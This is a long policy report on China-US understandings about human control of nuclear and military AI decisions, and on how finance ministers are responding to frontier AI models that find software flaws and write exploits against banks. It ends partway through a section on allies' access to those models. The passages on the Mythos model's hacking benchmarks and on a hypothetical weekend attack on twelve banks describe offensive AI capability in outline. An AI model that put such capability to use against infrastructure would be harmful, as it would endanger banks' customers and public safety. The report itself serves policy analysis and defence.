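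*Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), from the Singapore research institute RSIS, noted that both governments had set low expectations for Geneva, and suggested human control over nuclear weapons as a subject for later rounds. In August 2024 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, agreed to hold a second round "at an appropriate time", according to China Daily (2024). Donald Trump won the US presidential election that November, and the Biden administration left office in January 2025 without holding a second round.

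Asia Society attributes the channel's collapse mainly to its staffing. The channel depended on diplomats and White House staff, who leave with a president, and no agency with technical knowledge and authority over frontier models was in charge of it. This explains why the talks did not resume under Trump, but not the five-month delay from August to January, when the same people were still in their jobs. Neither government has given a reason for that delay. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, in the newsletter aisafetychina, two years passed without direct talks on AI safety before Trump and Xi agreed on a new dialogue in May 2026.

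### The Lima statement

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024, eleven days after the American election. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), both men "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* (2024) prints China's main readout beside the American one. The Chinese readout has the same sentence, with "stressed" in place of "affirmed".

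The White House added that both leaders had stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The main Chinese readout leaves out this sentence and the American references to AI risks and safety, and mentions only cooperation and "AI for good". *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the next day, includes the sentence on military AI and mentions both risks and safety. Beijing therefore accepted the sentence on military AI but gave it less prominence than the one on nuclear weapons.

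Two readouts with nearly identical sentences are almost as good evidence of agreement as a communiqué, because officials must have settled the words together. Sullivan confirmed this to reporters in Lima, describing the sentence as an agreement that the two sides had not had at Woodside and the first statement of its kind between them (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

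Washington seems to have wanted the agreement more than Beijing did. The Lowy Institute's *Reading between lines* cites earlier reports that American officials had been pushing a reluctant China, and notes that the sentence on the agreement comes at the very end of the main body of the Chinese readout. A reporter reminded Sullivan that China had recently refused to sign a text from a military AI summit in Seoul that also dealt with AI and nuclear launches, and asked what had changed. Sullivan declined to speak for Beijing.

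China may have accepted the Lima sentence because it required so little. China has long resisted talks about its nuclear arsenal, which is growing from a low base. Asia Financial cites a Pentagon estimate of 500 operational warheads, rising to more than 1,000 by 2030, against 1,770 deployed by the United States and 1,710 by Russia. Sullivan distinguished arms control, which concerns how many weapons a country has and where it puts them, from "nuclear risk reduction", which covers practices for avoiding mistakes. The Lima sentence concerns only risk reduction, so China could accept it without discussing its warheads.

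### What the nuclear pledge leaves out

Several steps come before a decision to use nuclear weapons. Satellites and radars look for incoming missiles, analysts judge whether a warning is real, and staff draw up options and targets. The leader then decides, and the order has to reach the crews who launch the weapons. The Lima sentence covers the leader's decision but sets no limit on AI in the earlier steps.

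Suppose an AI system combines satellite and radar data and reports, with 97% confidence, that missiles will land in twelve minutes. Another system ranks the possible responses and puts immediate retaliation first. The president reads both results and orders retaliation. A human has made the decision, as both governments promised, but machines supplied nearly all the information the president had.

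False warnings of this kind have happened with much simpler technology. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles in flight. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a malfunction, partly because a real attack would probably have begun with more. He made this judgement well before any leader had a decision to make, so a government could give his job to software today without breaking the Lima pledge.

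The United States, Britain and France had already used wider wording in a paper for a 2022 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, where they promised human control over all actions critical to informing or carrying out a nuclear decision. The part about informing a decision would cover Petrov's job and, arguably, the ranking of targets.

The Lima sentence also provides no way to check compliance. Satellites that photograph missile silos can't show what software a command centre runs, and neither country would open its command system to the other's inspectors. Even an inspection would show only what the software did that day. The two governments didn't explain what "control" means either, so it could describe a leader who has time and independent advice or one who presses a button when prompted.

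A year later the UN General Assembly adopted a broader resolution, which demands human control and oversight of all nuclear "command, control and communications systems", including any that use AI. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), 118 states voted in favour, nine voted against and 44 abstained. The United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea were among the nine. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) adds that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained, which puts China among the abstainers.

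Britain and France voted against a demand that closely resembles their own 2022 promise, so the votes against it do not show that these governments want machines to control their nuclear weapons. RSIS offers a simpler explanation, that nuclear-armed states do not want anyone else to set conditions on how they deploy their weapons. Two presidents who volunteer a statement can each interpret it as they choose, but more than a hundred other states could also interpret a General Assembly demand.

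### Military AI beyond the nuclear question

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The United States and China both endorsed the first outcome document, in The Hague in 2023. The United States endorsed the second, in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. Neither country endorsed the third, negotiated in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026.

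Support from other countries has also fallen. More than 60 states backed the Seoul text. In A Coruña, 35 of the 85 states attending signed on the day, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, Dawn, 2026). Delegates told Waldersee that strained relations between the United States and its European allies had made some governments wary of signing anything jointly. The total has since risen to 45, according to the list in *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Britain, France and Pakistan are the only nuclear-armed states on that list.

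The A Coruña text (REAIM, 2026) is not legally binding, but it is more specific than anything Washington and Beijing have agreed. It asks states to use AI decision aids to "support, not replace" human judgement. The right degree of human involvement depends on the situation, on what the system does and on the people operating it, including their training and how tired they are. The text also encourages states to consider voluntary confidence-building measures, such as exchanging policies, joint tabletop exercises and ways to communicate in a crisis. A commission of experts set up through REAIM had recommended a binding agreement on human control over nuclear decisions, but the states left that out of the text.

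The Netherlands and South Korea also took the subject to the General Assembly. In 2024 a draft resolution on military AI passed in committee by 165 votes to two, with Russia and North Korea against, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. It asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. The 2025 resolution did little more than arrange informal discussions in Geneva. It had the support of 167 states, but the United States joined Russia and North Korea in voting against it. The change of US president probably explains that vote better than the modest change in the text does.

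The table compares the American and Chinese positions. Votes are listed as for, against and abstaining. "Not opposed" means the country neither voted against nor abstained.

| Text | Support | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REAIM, The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 states | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| UN committee on autonomous weapons, 2023 | 164–5–8 | Not opposed | Abstained |
| REAIM, Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 states | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
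| UN committee on military AI, 2024 | 165–2–6 | Not opposed | Not opposed |
| UN General Assembly on military AI, 2025 | 167–5–5 | Against | Not opposed |
| UN General Assembly on AI in nuclear command, 2025 | 118–9–44 | Against | Abstained |
| REAIM, A Coruña, 2026 | 45 states | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

#### Autonomous weapons

The oldest of these talks concerns lethal autonomous weapons, which critics call "killer robots". As Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, once a person activates such a weapon, it selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the strike. The person may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. Some military drones are not autonomous in this sense because a remote pilot chooses each target, and some autonomous weapons use no AI.

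States have discussed lethal autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a new rule. The General Assembly does not need consensus, and in 2023 its disarmament committee approved a first resolution on these weapons. The United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* lists Russia and India among the five opponents. By October 2026, 163 states supported a call to negotiate an instrument.

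The treaty's parties met in Geneva the following month. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Early on 21 November the conference agreed on a compromise, under which government experts will spend two years drafting an instrument and then recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling this a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions are reasonable, because drafting an instrument goes further than discussing one, but UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of 2026.

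### Shenzhen, November 2026

The day before the Geneva conference closed, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that Washington and Beijing had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. Trump and Xi had met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the margins of an Asia-Pacific summit. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries Bessent's words from a television interview, in which he used "SI", for superintelligence, as the administration's name for AI. He described the understanding in three ways:

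- humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes";
- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions";
- nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

The first of these promises would apply to a drone choosing which of two trucks to hit, while the last covers only the start of a large operation and would allow almost anything afterwards.

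The Chinese account is more general. Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and to ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relied on the state news agency Xinhua. The article does not mention the military in this context. DNA's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?* quotes Xi saying nearly the same at the White House in September, so his statement in Shenzhen is little evidence of what the two presidents agreed there.

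VOA reports that no written statement from the talks contained the agreement. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the American side had not yet published a readout a day after the meeting. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent* for The Epoch Times, reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but those remarks are too vague to confirm Bessent's version.

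The evidence for Shenzhen is much weaker than for Lima, where both governments released the same sentence. It consists of one cabinet member's recollection, which Bessent has given in three versions, and a Chinese phrase that is compatible with all of them. China's silence does not show that Bessent was wrong, since Xi may well have agreed in conversation to something his officials preferred not to publish.

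### What counts as human involvement

TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* points out that neither government has said which actions are "major" or how anyone would monitor compliance. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, asks whether approving a whole operation would be enough, or whether a commander would have to confirm each attack. Either arrangement includes a person but can leave that person with very little control.

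A commander might approve a two-day operation against air defences along a stretch of coast and release 300 drones, each with software that finds and attacks radars without further human approval. A human launched the operation, so it satisfies the narrowest of Bessent's three versions, but it fails the broadest because no person takes part in the hundreds of decisions to attack that follow. By the usual definition these drones are lethal autonomous weapons, which about 100 states were trying to restrict in Geneva that week.

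Suppose a commander approves a whole drone operation, and on the second evening a crew parks a mobile radar beside a clinic. The laws of war require an attacker to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and to take feasible precautions. The commander weighed those questions two days earlier, before the radar was there. She could have kept more control by approving a smaller operation, perhaps for two hours over open country, with a way to recall the drones. Approving a whole operation is not necessarily careless, but the control it leaves depends on such limits, and Bessent mentioned none.

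Suppose an officer must confirm every strike, and the software proposes a target every 30 seconds through a twelve-hour shift, for a total of 1,440 decisions. This arrangement satisfies all three of Bessent's versions. But if the software is right 19 times out of 20 and the officer confirms everything, 72 strikes will hit the wrong target. To prevent those strikes, a tired officer would have to overrule software they know is usually right, with only 30 seconds for each decision.

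Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under wartime pressure. He also said that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their opponents. Long pauses for reflection would defeat the purpose of a system bought for speed, so commanders using it would be under time pressure by design.

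An officer with ten minutes per target and access to the original images might have real control, even with the same software. Control also depends on what the system does if an exhausted operator fails to respond. A system that requires approval will hold fire, while one that fires unless somebody objects will go ahead. The phrase "a human being involved" does not distinguish between these arrangements. The A Coruña text at least touches on these differences when it mentions training and fatigue.

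### Empty promise or first step

Critics can argue that the pledge changed nobody's behaviour, and Sullivan's own words support much of their case. He told reporters in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI. MacCarthy and Schonander observe that the two governments negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement, but not whether to follow the policy, which each already favoured for its own reasons. Bessent's version is open to a different objection, that armies do want more autonomy in ordinary operations and its terms are loose enough to allow it.

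Critics can also point to other US actions. The United States voted against both 2025 resolutions and opposed the plan for binding rules on autonomous weapons. On 30 September 2026, its Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. These actions do not strictly contradict Bessent, because a new command could still require human approval. But two Senate bills meant to preserve human accountability in military AI have not passed, so neither has made the promise legally binding at home.

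Sullivan's answer was that "you need to start somewhere". He was concerned about the long-term danger that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything about either nuclear weapons or AI. Given that danger, an easy promise is a sensible first agreement. The promise may also have some force inside each government, because an officer who proposes to automate a launch decision now has to explain why that would not break the president's word. MacCarthy and Schonander don't regard the lack of bargaining as a defect. They suggest Lima as a model for later understandings, because a government is likely to keep a promise that it had its own reasons to make.

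The argument that the Lima sentence was a useful first step depends on a second step following. Sullivan hoped the sentence would be a foundation, but he had no assurance that Trump's team would build on it. In mid-2026 Asia Society still described it as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. If Bessent's account is accurate, the case for Lima is stronger, because Shenzhen was a large second step that extended the idea from nuclear weapons to other military operations under a different American president.

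For now, Lima can more fairly be called an agreement than Shenzhen. The Lima sentence is narrow, but both governments published it, and other states can quote it back to them. For Shenzhen to have the same standing, the two governments would have to publish matching wording and define "major". Liao also wants them to work through concrete scenarios in which an AI error starts or escalates a war, which he says are still lacking. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

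## Finance ministers and AI-enabled attacks on banks

G7 finance ministers had been preparing for cyberattacks on banks for about a decade when, in April 2026, Anthropic announced an AI model that could find thousands of serious software flaws and write working attacks that used them.

Banks share much of their software, so a bank that pays to find a flaw in a program used by hundreds of others gets only a small part of the benefit. Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Mythos moment?* that firms may therefore spend too little on finding and reporting flaws. They see this as a reason for governments to coordinate the search.

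### What Claude Mythos showed

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave it only to selected partners because of its hacking ability. In the company's own tests, it found thousands of serious "zero-day" flaws (ones unknown to the software's makers) in every major operating system and web browser. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, by IMF staff members Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026), describes two of them: a bug in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years, and a 16-year-old bug in the video software FFmpeg that more than a million automated test runs had missed.

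After finding a flaw, an intruder has to write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to get in, and then work through the network to the computers that hold money or data. Mythos could do much of this too. It scored 84% on a test of writing exploits for the Firefox browser, compared with 15.2% for the best earlier model. Britain's AI Security Institute also tested it on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, which the ESRB estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish without human help, though it did so in only some of its ten attempts.

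Mythos's hacking skill came from general improvements in coding and reasoning. Anthropic had not trained it specifically to hack, so other developers could expect the same skill to appear in their models. Keeping one model from the public could therefore give defenders only a short head start. Within weeks, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which did slightly better than Mythos on the Institute's expert-level tasks (71.4% against 68.6%).

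The attacks are also cheap. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a full attack uses about 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. That would cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos, about a fifth as much with other leading models, and as little as $50 to $100 with the cheapest. These prices are for an attempt, which may fail partway through if the model is weak. According to the ESRB, models from the end of 2025 completed only 34% of the simulated break-in on average.

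Some officials were wary of the company's claims. That spring, Banco de España (2026) pointed out that the evidence came only from Anthropic, and that the announcement might partly be meant to promote the company in a competitive market. The British tests resolved much of this concern by independently confirming the model's skill, although they used a simulated network rather than a real bank's.

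Financial authorities reacted quickly to Mythos. In April the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, called in the heads of large American banks to discuss it. The European Central Bank planned to question banks about the model, according to a Reuters report that Aldasoro and colleagues cite. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, warned the same month that the global financial system was not ready for AI's cyber threats. In early May the US government announced that it would evaluate new models from the big technology companies before their release, according to The Star's *IMF warns of 'inevitable' AI-powered threats to global financial system* (2026). Foreign banks also wanted access to Mythos, and this became a separate dispute once the US government restricted access.

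### From one flaw to a shortage of cash

Adrian and colleagues worry more about familiar attacks on many institutions at once than about new kinds of attack. A hypothetical case shows how simultaneous attacks could lead to a financial crisis.

Suppose twelve banks in one country use the same program to transfer files, and a criminal gang's AI finds a flaw in it. A gang of ten people might once have had time to break into only one or two of the banks. With AI agents, the gang breaks into all twelve over a weekend and locks their records.

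On Monday the twelve banks cannot send payments. Banks that do not use the program are also affected, because they do not receive money they were expecting from the twelve. Customers cannot see their balances and do not know whether the outage is temporary or their savings are gone. Fake audio of a chief executive admitting to huge losses would make matters worse. As each bank reopens, many customers move their money out.

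One of the twelve banks with €100 billion in deposits might hold €15 billion in cash and central bank reserves, with the rest in loans and bonds. If customers withdraw €20 billion, the bank has to find another €5 billion quickly. It would normally borrow from other banks, but they are keeping their cash in case their own customers leave. It sells bonds instead, as do other banks in the same position. Bond prices fall, so banks that the gang never attacked also lose money. The IMF warned in May that extreme losses from cyber incidents could strain banks' funding and raise doubts about their solvency.

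Authorities can interrupt this chain. A central bank can lend to a solvent bank that is short of cash if the systems for making the loan still work. Deposit insurance gives small savers less reason to rush to withdraw their money. Neither measure restores a bank's records, which may be why the Bank of England is working with banks on what its deputy governor called deep cyber-recovery options, according to The Indian Express. The deputy governor also said banks could no longer assume their defences would withstand an AI-enabled attack.

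The link from an outage to mass withdrawals is the least certain part of the chain. Adrian and colleagues cite failures of central bank payment systems at the Bank of England in 2023 and in the euro area in February 2025 as evidence that technical problems can spread to core markets. Neither failure started a bank run, but both were technical faults that officials could explain fairly soon. Officials would find it much harder to explain away an attack by someone who still has access and may strike again.

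### Which flaws to repair first

In July 2026 Satsuki Katayama, Japan's minister for finance and financial services, said that banks could not count on fixing every flaw at once. They would have to "decide the order of priority", she told Jiji Press in an interview that Nation Thailand carried.

Suppose an AI model finds 1,000 flaws in a bank's systems at once and the bank's engineers can fix 50 a week. Fixing them all takes 20 weeks. If 40 of the flaws would let an intruder reach payments or deposits, and the engineers start with those, they will close all 40 within a week. If they fix the flaws in random order, about 20 of those 40 will still be open after ten weeks.

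Deciding which flaws to fix first is difficult. Engineers usually rank flaws by severity on a scale that runs to 10, but the score doesn't account for what a flaw would expose at a particular bank. The ESRB adds that frontier models can chain several minor flaws into a serious attack, so a bank that fixes the highest-scoring flaws first could leave open the minor ones an attacker needs. Katayama suggested that priority areas could include measures to prevent deposit outflows and money laundering. Starting with deposit outflows makes sense if the main fear is a bank run.

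Patches can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, then attack anyone who has not yet installed the patch. The ESRB expects frontier models to shorten the time available for patching from weeks to hours. In the example above, hundreds of flaws would stay open for far longer than that.

The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* of 13 October 2026 includes figures on how long software suppliers have to fix a flaw before attackers use it. Suppliers had almost no time in more than 70% of cases that year, up 20 percentage points from a year earlier, according to The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*. The share was about 20% in 2018, LB.ua reports. In 2021 suppliers typically had close to 300 days, according to Radio Generation's *IMF warns AI investment correction, debt and cyberattacks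 could destabilise markets* (2026).

In the IMF's June note, Adrian and colleagues define a similar measure as the share of exploited flaws that attackers first used on or before the day the flaw became public. The 70% is therefore a share of exploited flaws, not of all flaws, most of which may never be exploited. The 2026 figure also covers only part of a year. If the IMF sorts flaws by the year they became public, it cannot yet count those from 2026 that attackers will first use in 2027, which would make attackers look somewhat faster than they are.

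Most of the increase came before Mythos. The share had already risen from about 20% to about 50% between 2018 and 2025, so the new models at most sped up an existing trend. Aldasoro and colleagues found a similar pattern in the number of critical flaws that researchers report, which rose from about seven a day in 2018–21 to ten a day in 2022–25, and to almost 20 a day after 1 April 2026. They caution that a larger software industry and more people looking for flaws also push the number up.

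### Whether AI helps defenders as much

Banks can use the same AI models as attackers to find flaws in their own software. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave technology and financial firms access to Mythos for this purpose, and after the announcement Firefox's monthly security fixes rose sixfold. Each fix protects everyone who installs it. AI can also watch a network for odd behaviour, sort alarms and isolate an infected computer faster than staff can. *When machines attack* (2026), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute, calls frontier models a game changer in the threat landscape but also lists faster detection as one of the opportunities they offer defenders.

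On this view, the danger is temporary because old software contains a limited number of serious flaws, and attackers will have fewer to exploit if defenders find them first. Aldasoro and colleagues leave open whether the pace of repairs will fall again as the flaws run out. It may not, because programmers keep writing new code and later models may find flaws that earlier ones missed.

The main objection is that attackers and banks can both now find flaws quickly, but repairs are still slow. A bank has to test a patch before installing it, because a bad update can stop payments just as an attack can. It often has to wait for a supplier to write the patch, and some of its older systems may be very hard to secure. Regulators also require careful testing and approval of changes. They could allow a shorter procedure for urgent repairs, but more faulty updates would probably get through.

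Attackers also have the advantage of needing only one way in. Suppose a bank has 500 systems and each has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that an attacker can use. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one system has such a flaw is more than 99%. Even halving the risk for every system only reduces that probability to about 92%. The risk per system would have to fall to about 1 in 5,000 before the bank had a 90% chance of keeping the attacker out.

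This is why Adrian and colleagues put so much weight on limiting the "blast radius" of a break-in. A bank can divide its network so that someone who gets into the email system cannot reach the payment system. The attacker then has to exploit several weaknesses in the right order, and AI that monitors for unusual movement has more chances to detect the attack.

The ESRB concludes that attackers have a "decisive short to medium-term advantage", although defences should improve in the long run. The argument is persuasive for a small bank with old systems and few specialists, but less so for a large bank that has early access to the best models and can afford to use them. The IMF also expects developing countries to be more exposed, partly because their banks often rely on small suppliers that are slow to issue patches. These banks' unusual software may protect them a little, since AI is less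 effective against custom-built systems.

There is less evidence from real attacks than from tests. LB.ua reports that South Korea's president spoke of signs that attackers were using AI models against banks. But attackers do not publish their methods, as Aldasoro and colleagues note, so it is hard to tell from records of break-ins which tools they used.

### What the G7 has agreed

A year before Mythos, G7 finance ministers and central bank governors treated AI mainly as something to watch. In their May 2025 communiqué, they wanted to monitor risks to financial stability as more firms adopted AI, according to BOL's *G7 alerta para riscos da IA na estabilidade financeira* (2025). They also promised to keep strengthening their joint response to serious cyber incidents and mentioned the G7 Cyber Expert Group's work on AI.

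That group consists of officials from the seven countries' financial authorities and advises the ministers. *G7 Cyber Expert Group* (2025), a British government page, lists its publications going back to 2016. In September 2025 the group issued a statement on AI that mentioned automated exploit development, better phishing messages and malware that changes to avoid detection (G7 Cyber Expert Group, 2025). The group also warned that an incident at a widely used AI provider could affect many financial institutions. It had described the danger seven months before Mythos, but the statement set no guidance or regulatory expectations. It mostly listed questions for banks to ask themselves, such as whether their incident plans took account of AI.

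The ministers became more specific after Anthropic announced Mythos. In their communiqué of 19 May 2026, six weeks after the announcement, they pledged to share more information, identify best practices, better prepare the financial sector and map the cyber risks of AI models, according to Aldasoro and colleagues.

Japan wanted to go further. Katayama said in July that the G7 was preparing to examine common standards for AI security and defence, and that she hoped to be a bridge between the United States and Europe. Japan had a practical interest because its banks depended on American models. She described the American-led "AI hierarchy" as already established and was negotiating with Washington for access. She also wanted Japan, the United States and Europe to cooperate in case attackers used advanced Chinese models. China is not in the G7, so its officials would not help write the standards.

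On 15 October, at the IMF's annual meeting in Bangkok, Katayama announced that the G7 finance ministers had approved tabletop exercises on frontier AI, which their deputies had been discussing. In a tabletop exercise, officials talk through their response to an invented crisis without touching real systems. A Japanese official told reporters that G7 financial authorities will write the scenarios and use the results to revise their crisis manuals, and that private banks may take part in some of the exercises. A person familiar with the talks compared the exercises to a flight simulator for pilots, according to a Financial Times report relayed by LB.ua. Possible scenarios include a cyberattack that AI makes more powerful and an attack on AI infrastructure itself.

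On 17 April 2024, 23 financial authorities took part in a G7 exercise that assumed a large cyberattack on financial institutions in all seven countries at once (G7 Cyber Expert Group, 2024). AI is the new element in 2026, mainly because of its speed. The security company CrowdStrike, which Adrian and colleagues cite, found that intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to spread from the first computer they entered to others. CrowdStrike sells protection against such intruders, so it has some interest in reporting alarming figures. Still, if a crisis manual gives ministries two hours to set up a joint call, the attackers may have finished before the call begins.

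An exercise can cheaply expose that sort of problem, such as two authorities each expecting the other to warn the public, or nobody knowing who may order a payment system to close. Exercises can't repair software, and participants may be calmer than they would be in a real crisis. The Bangkok announcement concerned exercises, not the common standards that Katayama had raised in July. Standards would be harder to agree on because they would determine what banks in seven countries fix first and might require the banks' suppliers to help.

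### The Financial Stability Board and the G20

The G7 leaves out China, India and Brazil, whose banks use much of the same software as banks in G7 countries. All three countries belong to the G20, which gets most of its advice on this subject from the Financial Stability Board (FSB).

The FSB began its work on AI before Mythos and took a broader view. In a November 2024 report to the G20, it identified four ways AI could threaten the financial system: dependence on outside suppliers, markets that move together, cyberattacks, and poor models or data. It asked national authorities to monitor AI more closely and check whether their rules were adequate. In a 2025 follow-up, it proposed monitoring AI through surveys, contact with supervised firms and shared data. According to Adrian and colleagues, the FSB planned for 2026 a report on sound practices for adopting AI, reviews of how its members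 protect their financial systems from cyberattacks, and updated principles on cyber resilience.

Andrew Bailey's letter to G20 ministers at the end of August, which raised the risks of frontier AI, fitted into this existing programme. Although the FSB cannot force any country to adopt its recommendations, it can get American and Chinese financial officials to work on the same text about cyberattacks, which the G7 cannot do. But Aldasoro and colleagues acknowledge that geopolitics may limit how far countries share details of live threats. A government that suspects another of hacking its banks is unlikely to send it a list of those banks' unrepaired flaws.

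### Shared suppliers and borrowed money

Officials also worry about two financial risks from AI that need no attacker.

Many financial firms rely on the same few AI models and cloud companies, so if one supplier fails, all its customers may lose the same service at once. A shared model can also do damage without an outage or a break-in. Suppose 30 banks use one company's model to spot fraud, and an update makes it treat ordinary salary payments as suspicious. All 30 could block wages on the same payday. The damage depends on whether the banks can quickly switch to another supplier or do the work by hand, and authorities often lack the information to judge that in advance. Adrian and colleagues note that authorities have few standard measures of these dependencies and that supervision varies from country to country. The EU has gone further than most with its Digital Operational Resilience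 Act, which has set binding requirements for financial firms since January 2025.

The other risk comes from how AI is financed. Technology companies once paid for most of their AI investment out of their own income, but they now borrow heavily. The largest cloud and data-centre companies account for 10% of the world's new investment-grade bonds (those that rating agencies consider fairly safe), up from less than 1% in 2024. If AI earns less than investors expect, share prices could fall and some borrowers might not repay.

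"Circular" deals make the losses harder to predict. For example, a chipmaker might invest $10 billion in an AI company that promises to buy $10 billion of its chips. The chipmaker can then report a large order, and a bank may lend against it. If the AI company finds too few customers, the chipmaker loses both its investment and the order, and the bank may not be repaid. The IMF examined 14 deals of this general kind since 2023 and counted about $300 billion in equity, $650 billion in debt and $1.4 trillion in promised future revenue. The BIS had warned in June that companies often disclose the terms poorly and that several lenders might be relying on the same asset as security, according to Quartz (2026).

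In October 2025, the IMF's then chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, said that the AI boom relied mainly on equity, so a fall in AI shares need not spread through the financial system, according to Realtid's *IMF*. A year later, the IMF was warning that an AI correction could have global consequences. It cited the hedge fund Situational Awareness, which had borrowed heavily to bet on AI. When the fund lost money in July 2026, its lenders demanded more collateral and it had to sell assets.

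The Bank of England has followed the same trend, and in July it drew attention to growing borrowing in share markets and to bond sales by the AI giants. According to IMF figures from October, also reported by Realtid, hedge funds' gross positions in shares and borrowing to buy shares have grown since 2024 from 10% to about 15% of the GDP of advanced economies. The free cash flow of the largest cloud and data-centre companies (the money left after running costs and investment) is falling quickly, so they will find it harder to keep building without loans.

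Finance ministers have done most together about attacks, as the table shows.

| Risk | How it could spread | Joint work | Left to national or EU authorities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI-enabled attacks on banks | A flaw in shared software stops many banks at once | G7 exercises, incident protocols and information-sharing; FSB cyber principles | Supervising banks and their repairs |
| Reliance on the same models or suppliers | One failure or one shared error reaches many firms | FSB surveys and monitoring | Binding rules, such as the EU's |
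| Debt-financed AI investment | Falling share prices and unpaid loans pass losses to lenders | Warnings from the IMF and BIS | Any limits on borrowing |

Even on attacks, ministers work together only to prepare and share information. They have not set a common deadline for repairs or a common test for software suppliers. They mostly just monitor the risks from suppliers and debt. The IMF has proposed limits on AI-related borrowing, including capital requirements for banks that lend a lot to the sector (Bentzien, 2026, *IWF sieht drei Hauptrisiken für Finanzstabilität*). National or EU authorities would have to impose these limits. The limits would also slow investment that many governments are trying hard to attract, whereas cyberattack rehearsals cost little and don't upset any industry.

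However, the risks could arrive together. The IMF says that none of them would necessarily threaten the financial system alone, but that existing weaknesses could make them systemic. MyJoyOnline's *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks* reports that in the IMF's latest stress test, which combined an AI slowdown with trouble in bond markets, banks with 22% of global banking assets ended up with weak capital, up from 18% in the 2025 test. A bank with weak capital would struggle to keep its customers' deposits if its payment system then went down.

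## Critical infrastructure and allies' access to the strongest models

Power grids, water companies and hospitals are critical infrastructure, meaning that their failure would quickly endanger a society. Their software has the same kinds of flaws as banks' software. A model that finds these flaws helps whoever has it first, because a defender can repair flaws that an attacker would otherwise use. In 2026 the best models for this work came from American companies, so other governments had to ask for access. In June the US government cut off that access by letter.

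Access to the strongest models matters most for systems that only one country uses. Suppose a national grid operator runs 200 programs. Suppliers sell 150 of them around the world and already have such a model, which they use to find and patch flaws, so the operator benefits without using the model itself. Contractors wrote the other 50 for this operator alone, so nobody else has a reason to check them. The operator could send that code abroad for checking, but then people in another country would know the grid's weak points.

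At first Anthropic itself chose who could use Mythos. By June its Project Glasswing included about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, in sectors including energy, water, health and telecommunications, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*. Anthropic admitted no Chinese institutions, and MacCarthy and Schonander report that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a request from a Chinese think tank.

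### The order of 12 June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. Three days later the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both versions, wherever they lived and including Anthropic employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both versions off for everyone, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains.

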